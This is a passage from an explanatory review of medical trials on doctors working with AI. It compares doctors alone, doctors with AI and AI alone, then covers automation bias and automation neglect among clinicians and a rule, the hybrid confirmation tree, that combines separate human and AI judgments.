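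Commentators have blamed the result on poor prompts or on doctors sticking to their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested neither explanation. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial of workflows in which the AI gives its opinion before or after the doctor, started from this puzzle.

Members of the same group ran a second trial on management, the decisions that follow a diagnosis, such as when to stop a patient's blood thinners before surgery. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about five written cases, again with or without GPT-4. These questions often have no single right answer, so experts agreed on the scoring rules through a Delphi process, in which a panel revises its judgments over several rounds.

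This time GPT-4 helped. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that doctors using it gained 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two more minutes per case. They did almost as well as the model alone. Jonathan Chen, who led the trial, had long said that a person and a computer together would beat either one alone. In Medical Economics' *AI chatbots enhance physician decision-making, but don't replace it*, he said the study "challenges us to think about that more critically".

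*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists the scores from both trials and a third, in which 20 doctors worked on difficult published cases with a Google model. The score in the third trial was how often the right diagnosis appeared among ten suggestions. The last column below shows how far the pair's score moved from the doctors' score towards the AI's.

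| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Listing possible diagnoses (PaLM 2) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Management decisions (GPT-4) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

None of the three trials shows synergy, but doctors captured from about a tenth to nine-tenths of the AI's advantage, and two of the trials used the same model. A stronger AI made synergy hard to reach, but it didn't determine how far the pair fell short of the AI alone. The difference may come from the tasks, the scoring or how the doctors used the tool, and three trials are too few to separate these explanations.

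### Newer models

The gap between doctors and AI on written cases has grown since GPT-4, which is now several generations old. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports results for o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. On diagnostic reasoning, o1 scored 97% and doctors scored 74%. On management reasoning, o1 scored 89% and doctors scored 34%, a lead of 55 points compared with 8 for GPT-4. The doctors' scores are close to those in the earlier trials, which suggests the tests were similarly difficult.

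More recent models have kept that lead. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares doctors with several models on about 150 primary care cases. On choosing tests and examinations, Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3 out of 100, Moonshot's Kimi 86.4 and the doctors 66.9. On initial treatment, the same three scored 86.6, 82.4 and 61.2. Models still differ in ability, though. Google's Gemini scored 62.9 on treatment, barely ahead of the doctors.

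These comparisons score doctors and models separately, so it is much less certain whether the gap between the doctor-AI pair and the AI alone has grown. To stay within a percentage point of o1 on management reasoning, doctors using it would have to score about 88%, twice what doctors with GPT-4 achieved. They might do so by accepting nearly everything the model proposed, but then they would add little of their own.

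Doctors can gain more from a model than they did in 2023. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. They changed answers from wrong to right nearly five times as often as from right to wrong. This 12-point improvement is large, but it can still leave the pair well behind the AI if the model is strong enough.

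### The Nairobi clinics

All these results come from written cases. The largest body of data from live care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient record as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers optional advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but may then ignore it.

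*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to Penda clinicians, a randomly chosen half of whom had the AI tool. Independent doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. These differences are substantial because errors were common. The published figures imply that about 49% of visits in the AI group had a treatment error, compared with about 57% in the other group.

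The tool alone may not explain the headline results, because the AI group also received a management campaign that the other group did not. In the tool's first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower in the AI group, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians in that group left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who never saw the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, appointed peer champions, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues in acting on alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other.

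The doctors who judged the visits saw only the notes, and two doctors reading the same notes agreed only modestly on whether there had been an error. The tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Patients' own reports did not differ significantly between the groups. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

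A later trial at the same clinics measured patients' health directly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025 and counted treatment failures within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. As before, experts who read the notes rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group.

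Neither study had an AI-alone arm, so they can show augmentation but not synergy. Such an arm would have been hard to define, because AI Consult comments on a clinician's work and doesn't see patients itself. In the study by Agweyu and colleagues, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified only 28% of the time.

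### Does review by a doctor lower accuracy?

In August 2026 a dispute broke out over what such evidence means for medicine. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), a JAMA essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, argues that AI alone is likely to outperform both doctors and doctors with AI at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They think a doctor who checks a better AI's work is more likely to make it worse than to improve it. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that Neal Khosla runs an AI clinic company and that Vinod Khosla has invested in both that company and OpenAI.

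The essay relies on the split that Vaccaro and colleagues found, the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone. It attributes the teams' poorer results partly to distrust, since experts are especially prone to override an algorithm even after learning it is more accurate. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay makes an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there.

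This claim holds up fairly well for average scores on written cases. In all three trials with a stronger AI, the pair scored below it, though only barely in one. There is less evidence about *review*, because the doctors in the 2024 trial were consulting a chatbot and had no finished diagnosis to check. The Kenyan alerts are closer to a test of review, because clinicians received specific advice. Most of it was good, and they often departed from it without a reason that experts accepted, but the experts judged from the record alone and had not met the patient as the clinicians had.

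The essay also treats old evidence unevenly. It dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT, as epocrates reports. But most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled are even older. Using their finding is partly defensible because it concerns which party is stronger, and better models make a stronger AI more common. Still, this means extrapolating from simple classifiers to systems that can explain themselves and answer questions.

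We also can't tell from average scores whether doctors prevent the worst errors. On the primary care cases from 2026, graders rated 20.7% of the doctors' answers poor or very poor, compared with 4.7% of Opus's, so the better models make fewer bad mistakes as well as fewer mistakes overall. But a test of 150 cases can easily miss an error that occurs once in 1,000. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* also cites a benchmark of 31 language models in which the models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, depending on the model.

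A doctor's review helps against such errors only if the doctor notices them. In the 2026 study of 46 doctors, those who had been right alone resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when no citation supported it, but only 35% of the time when one did. The protection that review provides can therefore vary widely even with the same doctors and the same model.

Critics of the essay object mainly to the use of written cases. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that, on complex reasoning, AI alone can beat doctors who use it, but argues that such tests miss much of what doctors do. Goh and colleagues themselves warned against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor. Clinicians had already gathered and summarised the facts for the cases in their study, and deciding what to ask and what matters is a large part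 of diagnosis.

This objection is now somewhat weaker for history-taking. In one study listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, doctors and a Google system each questioned actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. The system's top diagnosis was right 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the doctors. But the conversations took place by text chat, which was unfamiliar to the doctors and hid the patient's face, voice and movements.

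AI has also begun to do well at deciding what information to seek. In a simulated emergency department, OpenAI models requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for doctors, and diagnosed patients correctly more often. The simulated patients' answers came from hospital discharge summaries, though, which are tidier than what patients say on arrival. The objection remains strongest for physical examination, because the AI in these studies relied on findings that someone else had recorded and could not examine patients itself.

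Another argument for having doctors review AI diagnoses is about responsibility rather than accuracy. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop", because health care is delivered to people. Current rules on liability and payment also assume a supervising clinician. A society can decide to hold a doctor answerable for each diagnosis, and no accuracy trial could refute that decision. But someone who defends review for that reason should not assume that it also makes diagnoses more accurate, and should want to know what is lost if it doesn't.

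Sumant Ranji, a physician, also objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that better scores on separate tasks do not guarantee healthier patients. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, in which documentation improved but treatment failures did not fall significantly. The general point is sound and applies to nearly every result above, but the trial is weaker support because it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. It also compared clinicians with and without AI, so its disappointing result counts at least as much against the hybrid care that Ranji's side defends as against AI alone.

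Neither side has a three-arm trial in live care comparing the health worker alone, the health worker with AI, and the AI alone, but one is feasible. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with the first two arms. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Doctors on site then judged the plans without knowing which had AI input. The third arm could use a method from Penda, whose software ran in a "shadow mode" for the control group, recording its alerts without showing them to anyone. An AI could likewise write its own plan for every patient without showing it to the health worker, and the doctors on site could judge all three versions without the AI treating anybody. The AI's plan would still depend on the questions the health worker had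 asked and the findings they had written down.

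## Over-reliance and neglect of AI advice among clinicians

*Over-reliance* means that a doctor accepts wrong AI advice, and *under-reliance* means that a doctor rejects or ignores correct advice. The same doctors can do both, as the radiologists who read knee scans with a simulated AI did. Reducing one can increase the other, because a doctor who trusts all of the AI's advice less will reject more of the good advice along with the bad.

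### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

*Automation bias* is the tendency to over-rely on a machine. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested for it in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but serious,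 and a trained doctor should have been able to spot them.

The scoring resembled that of the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. Doctors earned 18 points if the diagnosis they chose as most likely was the best answer and 9 if it was reasonable. Each item on their lists of possible diagnoses, findings and next steps earned at most one point. A doctor who chose the wrong diagnosis therefore lost a large part of the score on that one answer.

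Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases where they appeared, they lowered scores in those cases by an average of about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

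The trial doesn't show how the doctors would have done without AI. The control group had good advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from wrong recommendations with the lost benefit of good ones. If unaided doctors would have scored 80%, about 5 of the 12 points between the raw averages would be lost benefit and 7 would be harm. The trial also doesn't show how often this harm would occur in practice, because the researchers chose how many recommendations would be wrong.

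### Machines or misinformation?

The doctors could have been misled simply because the information was wrong, and not because they were biased towards machines. A plausible but mistaken note from a senior colleague might have misled them just as badly.

The trial can't settle this, because all the wrong advice came from the same source. It needed another group of doctors who received identical wrong recommendations but believed a human specialist had written them. If those doctors lost as many points, the wrong information would be enough to explain the result. If they lost fewer, it would mean that doctors give wrong advice more weight when they think it comes from an AI. Showing correct advice under both labels would then reveal whether they trusted the AI more in general or were only worse at noticing its mistakes. Another group with no advice would provide a baseline for measuring the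 harm.

Under either explanation the doctors over-relied on AI, since they did worse when given wrong advice. But the two explanations call for different remedies. Warnings about AI might help doctors who defer to advice because it comes from a machine, but doctors who were persuaded by a plausible argument need a way to check it.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram appeared with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right grade.

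| Radiologists | Number | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about twice as often as the others, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

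The drop overstates the harm for the same reason as in Qazi's trial. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not compare these results with readings made without AI. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read. Requiring the exact grade is a strict test, because some mistakes would not change a woman's care. For example, the two highest grades both lead to a biopsy.

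Wrong AI advice also did harm in experiments that included unaided readings. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), it lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points among 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, and by 9 points among 78 who had. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested the effect of false alarms on nine readers of brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 when the AI marked a false aneurysm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

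An eye-tracking study suggests that wrong AI advice can affect where radiologists look, as well as what they decide. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. On those mammograms they also looked at the cancer less often and for less time, which would make the AI's mistake harder to catch.

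### Good advice with too little weight

The largest experiment on neglect is Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In it, 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely. Depending on the round, they saw the X-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both. They gave the probability of each abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer.

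The AI was CheXpert, an academic system that estimates the probability of each abnormality from the X-ray alone. Its AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

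To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues measured the weight that radiologists gave to the AI. They used the 68 who had judged the same patients both with and without it, and fitted the equation

log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction).

Odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The radiologist's own odds come from the reading without AI. The likelihood ratio is how much more common a given AI prediction is among patients with the abnormality than among those without it. A radiologist who gave full weight to both sources would have *b* = *d* = 1. The estimates were 0.88 for *d*, the weight on the radiologist's own judgment, and 0.26 for *b*, the weight on the AI. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI *automation neglect*.

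Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of fluid in the lungs at 20%, and the AI's prediction is eight times as common among patients who have it as among those who don't. Giving full weight to both the radiologist's estimate and the AI's prediction would raise the chance to 67%, but with the estimated weights it rises only to 34%.

If the radiologists had only given the AI's advice too little weight, it would still have helped them, because they would have moved in the right direction, though not far enough. But the advice made some of their judgments worse. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to correlation neglect, meaning that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence even though they and the AI had examined the same X-ray. A version of the model in which the radiologists allowed for this overlap fitted the data much worse.

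This second error can move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have an abnormality, a radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow puts the chance at 60%, and the AI's prediction is 30%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap becomes more suspicious, because 30% is higher than 10% and so looks like further evidence of an abnormality. But an AI that examined the same shadow would usually give a higher figure if the abnormality were there, so 30% may be a reason to become less suspicious. In the data, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' average probability rose, although the best use of the information would have lowered it.

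Gains and losses therefore cancel out in the average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. They gave too little weight to its informative predictions and were misled by some of its uncertain ones, so a single weight on AI advice can't classify them as trusting or distrustful.

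A poor opinion of the AI does not seem to explain the neglect. Of the radiologists surveyed at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate and only 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference either. Belief in the AI's accuracy may still matter in other settings. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI gave a qualitative recommendation and no probability. People again gave the AI too little weight, but the estimates suggest that they gave it more weight when they believed it was more accurate.

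CheXpert dates from 2019 and gave only probabilities, so the 0.26 figure may not apply to a language model that also explains its diagnosis. The specialists' average opinion, which served as the right answer, could also be wrong where the AI was right, though other ways of defining the right answer gave similar results. Clinicians still neglect advice from newer systems, as the Nairobi clinicians' response to GPT-4o's alerts showed.

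### Differences between radiologists

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied how the effects of AI assistance differed among 140 radiologists, using data on 15 abnormalities. With AI, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate on average and the rest did not. Error was the difference, in percentage points, between the probability a radiologist gave for an abnormality and the average probability given by specialists. The AI's effect ranged from 1.3 points more error to 1.4 points less, which is meaningful because radiologists' average errors without AI were between about 6 and 14 points.

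Yu and colleagues then tried to predict which radiologists would benefit, using three factors: whether they had more than six years' experience, specialised in chest imaging or had used AI tools before. None of these reliably predicted the effect, alone or combined. When all three were combined in one model, error fell by 0.07 points in the group predicted to gain more and by 0.09 in the group predicted to gain less.

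Skill was also a poor predictor of how much radiologists benefited from AI. The common belief that AI helps weaker doctors most can arise from a statistical mistake, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on some cases without AI will usually do better on them the second time, with or without help. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more when Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for each.

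*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) re-examined all 227 radiologists and also considered how well each one's confidence matched their accuracy. Among radiologists who were equally good at judging their own accuracy, the less accurate ones gained only about 0.7 percentage points more from AI for each standard deviation of skill. According to Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically also gained more. A hospital deciding who should use an AI may therefore learn more from testing how well radiologists judge their own accuracy than from reading their CVs, though Yu and colleagues recommend measuring the benefit directly on a realistic set of cases.

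The quality of the AI's prediction mattered far more than any of the traits Yu and colleagues tested. When the AI was within 20 points of the specialists' average, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by 16.8 points, so one such mistake cancels the benefit of about 25 good predictions. The 16.8-point estimate is rough because mistakes that large occurred in only 371 readings, compared with 176,130 readings in the most accurate group.

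### What tips the balance

Researchers have proposed several conditions that push clinicians towards over-reliance or neglect, with uneven evidence. The AI's confidence is among the best supported. Agarwal and colleagues randomly varied whether radiologists saw the AI's prediction, so it is fairly certain that the AI helped when it confidently predicted a healthy result and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It is less certain that the uncertainty itself caused the harm, because those cases may have been difficult in other ways.

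The same experiment suggests that AI helps radiologists who are unsure and harms those who are already confident that nothing is wrong. This finding is weaker because radiologists' answers can vary between readings of the same scan. A group selected for confident and mostly correct first readings would tend to do slightly worse on another reading even without AI.

Showing doctors how far to trust a particular answer can reduce their over-reliance on language models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also learned ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and saw a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language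 models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is randomised evidence for the signals used together, though the interval is wide. The trial doesn't show which part worked, or whether the doctors examined the cases more carefully or just followed the traffic light. If they followed the light, they were relying on a second AI judgment to correct the first, and the benefit would depend on the other models not sharing ChatGPT's mistakes. The trial also can't show whether a newer model reduces or increases over-reliance, since both groups saw the same model.

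*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, describes research in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. The effect was particularly strong when the AI's explanation came first. Deferring more is harmful only when the advice is wrong, so this result alone doesn't show that doctors should always see the AI's advice second. Judging the case first also doesn't stop doctors from neglecting AI advice. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI little weight even though they had also read the same patients' X-rays without it, and about half of them had always done so beforehand.

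Some newer tools give doctors little chance to think before they see advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, tested a tool that makes suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the patient. The study also found signs of over-reliance, but it was not designed to compare early advice with late advice.

The findings on experience seem to conflict. Less experienced readers followed wrong suggestions more often in the mammography and aneurysm experiments, but years of experience did not predict who benefited in the much larger chest X-ray data. These findings can both be true if inexperienced doctors follow both good and bad advice more often, since the two effects would partly cancel over a normal mix of cases. A 2025 study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*,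 fits this explanation. The models' suggested diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

The evidence that experience protects against wrong advice is moderate at best, because the mammography experiment had only five very experienced readers and the aneurysm study had only nine readers in all. Familiarity with AI isn't a reliable substitute for experience, since the doctors in Qazi's study had trained for 20 hours and still followed wrong advice.

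Doctors who see an AI make errors early on may neglect its advice later, but the clinical evidence is limited. Agarwal and colleagues compare their results with work by Dietvorst and colleagues, who found in 2015, in experiments that did not involve medical diagnosis, that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a senior radiologist warned the researchers that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software and might therefore distrust AI.

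The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may instead become less vigilant when an AI rarely errs. In the mammography experiment, radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, which may have encouraged them to trust the rest. Testing this would require showing another group the same suggestions with the errors first.

Time pressure is a plausible cause of over-reliance, since checking advice takes time. MedPath's registration entry for Qazi's trial lists it as a suspected factor, but all the doctors had the same 75 minutes, so the trial could not measure its effect. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists had no explicit time limit and took 4% longer with AI. They still misused its predictions, so both over-reliance and neglect can occur without haste. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education,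 cites research in which people deferred to an AI more when its answers were harder to verify.

The evidence is weakest for fear of blame. This fear could lead doctors to follow the AI so that they don't have to explain overruling a correct warning, or to ignore it so that they don't have to defend a machine's mistake. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that doctors who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias, but the mammography experiment did not test this.

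Agarwal and colleagues checked whether worries about liability make radiologists willing to raise their suspicions but not to lower them. They found otherwise, as radiologists lowered their probability estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. But the study used the cases of past patients, and nobody could sue over a missed diagnosis. A doctor who might have to defend the decision in court could respond differently.

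## Combining separate judgments instead of giving advice

Doctors who see an AI's advice may ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. If the person and the AI judge each case separately and a fixed rule combines their answers, the person can't make either mistake and never has to work out how far to trust the AI.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

The *hybrid confirmation tree* is a rule of this kind for yes-or-no questions. One person and the AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without the AI's help, and that answer is final.

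Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give formulas for comparing the tree with AI as advisor. Let *p* be the accuracy of each person and *a* the accuracy of the AI. If all their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

*pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*ap*.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second and third cover cases where only one of the two is right and the tiebreaker sides with that one, which is the person in the second term and the AI in the third.

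The accuracy of advice depends on how people respond when the AI contradicts them. If they accept a share *h* of correct opposing advice and a share *f* of wrong opposing advice, it is

*pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*ah*.

This formula assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, which is nearly true. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis with a voice assistant, participants changed their diagnosis in 1.2% of trials when the AI agreed with them and in 45.7% when it contradicted them.

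Suppose people are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, and people accept 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice when it contradicts their own answer. The table shows the share of all cases in which each method gives the right answer.

| First person | AI | Share of cases | Right with advice | Right with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 68% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| right | wrong | 12% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
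| wrong | right | 17% | 5.8% | 13.6% |
| wrong | wrong | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | | 100% | 83.4% | 91.2% |

A person with advice decides better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone, and the tree does better than all three. The tree's whole advantage over advice comes from the third row, where the advised person usually sticks to a wrong answer and the tiebreaker usually does not repeat it.

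### Gains in ten datasets

The acceptance rates in the example are the averages that Berger and colleagues found in ten datasets, with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Four datasets were medical, and the others covered tasks such as spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The researchers took judgments that people had made without AI in earlier experiments, paired them in every possible way, and worked out what the tree would have decided. They did not run the tree with live participants.

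The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. These are the medical results:

| Task | Tree's gain over advice (points) | 95% interval | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 109 dermatologists | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 33% |
| Skin lesions, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 35% |
| Colon lesions, 10 expert endoscopists | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 20% |
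| Colon lesions, 11 less experienced endoscopists | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 25% |

The gain in the worked example, 7.8 points, is larger than any measured gain, mainly because real errors are correlated. The formula assumes that tiebreakers who are right 80% of the time overall are also right 80% of the time when the first person and the AI disagree. In the data, tiebreakers settled 71% of disagreements correctly when the AI was right, but only 47% when it was wrong. People in these datasets were right roughly 69% of the time overall, so 71% is about what we would expect if errors were independent, and 47% is far lower. Cases that the AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. Using these two rates for the tiebreaker instead of 80% lowers the tree's accuracy in the example from 91.2% to 85.7%, which is still 2.3 points better than advice but less than a point better than the AI alone.

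The tree departs from the AI's answer only when two people independently reject it. It therefore beats the AI exactly when two people who both disagree with the AI are right more often than not, which is the same condition as for human correction. If errors were independent and each person were right with probability *p*, the tree would beat the AI whenever the AI's accuracy was below *p*² / [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²], which is 94% when *p* is 80%. But the pooled figures from the ten datasets imply that two people correctly overruled the AI in about 6% of cases and wrongly overruled it in about 6%, so on average the tree did roughly as well as the AI alone.

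### When the tree does worse, and what it costs

When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people who received the AI's advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working alone. A person who rightly disagrees with the AI's advice makes the final decision, but with the tree, a colleague can overturn their answer. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. A hospital that keeps doctors involved mainly to catch the AI's rare, serious errors may care more about accuracy in the 23% of cases where the AI was wrong.

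The tree also does badly when tiebreakers are close to guessing, because people who can barely do a task gain more from following a good AI than from asking someone equally unskilled. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. In three conditions where participants saw the AI's verdict with its accuracy rate or an explanation, advice beat the tree by up to 6 percentage points.

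The tree requires a second person in a share of cases that ranged from 20% for the expert endoscopists to 49% for the hotel reviews. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most experienced staff for the tiebreaks, since they would see only the contested cases. A department that already has two people judge every case would need fewer judgments, but one that relies on a single doctor would need more.

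Getting a second judgment also takes time. A second air traffic controller might have time to judge a conflict predicted 15 minutes ahead, but not one in a short-term alert. The tree doesn't suit choosing a solution either, because the controller and the AI may propose different solutions that are both right.

### Discrimination and willingness

People can make poor use of advice because they can't tell when it is right, or because they accept too much or too little of it. Berger and colleagues separate the two with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The signal here is that the AI is right and the person wrong. The model has two quantities:

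*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The *discrimination ability*, *d*′, is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The *response bias*, *c*, is positive for someone inclined to reject advice and negative for someone inclined to accept it.

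People accepted 34% of good advice and 20% of bad advice. They could tell the two apart only slightly (*d*′ = 0.43), and they leaned towards rejecting all advice (*c* = 0.63). Berger and colleagues blame both weaknesses for the poor results of advice. Their model correctly predicted in 37 of 41 comparisons whether the tree or advice would do better.

Applying the same formulas to the tiebreakers, who in effect accepted 71% of the AI's correct answers and 53% of its wrong ones, gives a *d*′ of 0.48 and a *c* of −0.31. Judging by *d*′, tiebreakers were hardly better than advised people at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They sided with the AI more often because, unlike the first person, they had not already reached the opposite answer. Since the AI was usually right, siding with it more often was enough to improve accuracy.

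This suggests that advised people could do better by accepting the AI's advice more often, which would be cheaper than adding a second person. Suppose advised people in the worked example were no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, but accepted about 85% of correct opposing advice and 72% of wrong opposing advice. They would be right 85.7% of the time, the same as the tree with realistic tiebreakers. But they would have to defer to the AI in most disagreements while knowing that they often could not tell whether it was right. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists did not do this even when offered a bonus, and few hospitals would want to train doctors to do it.

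### Two people against one

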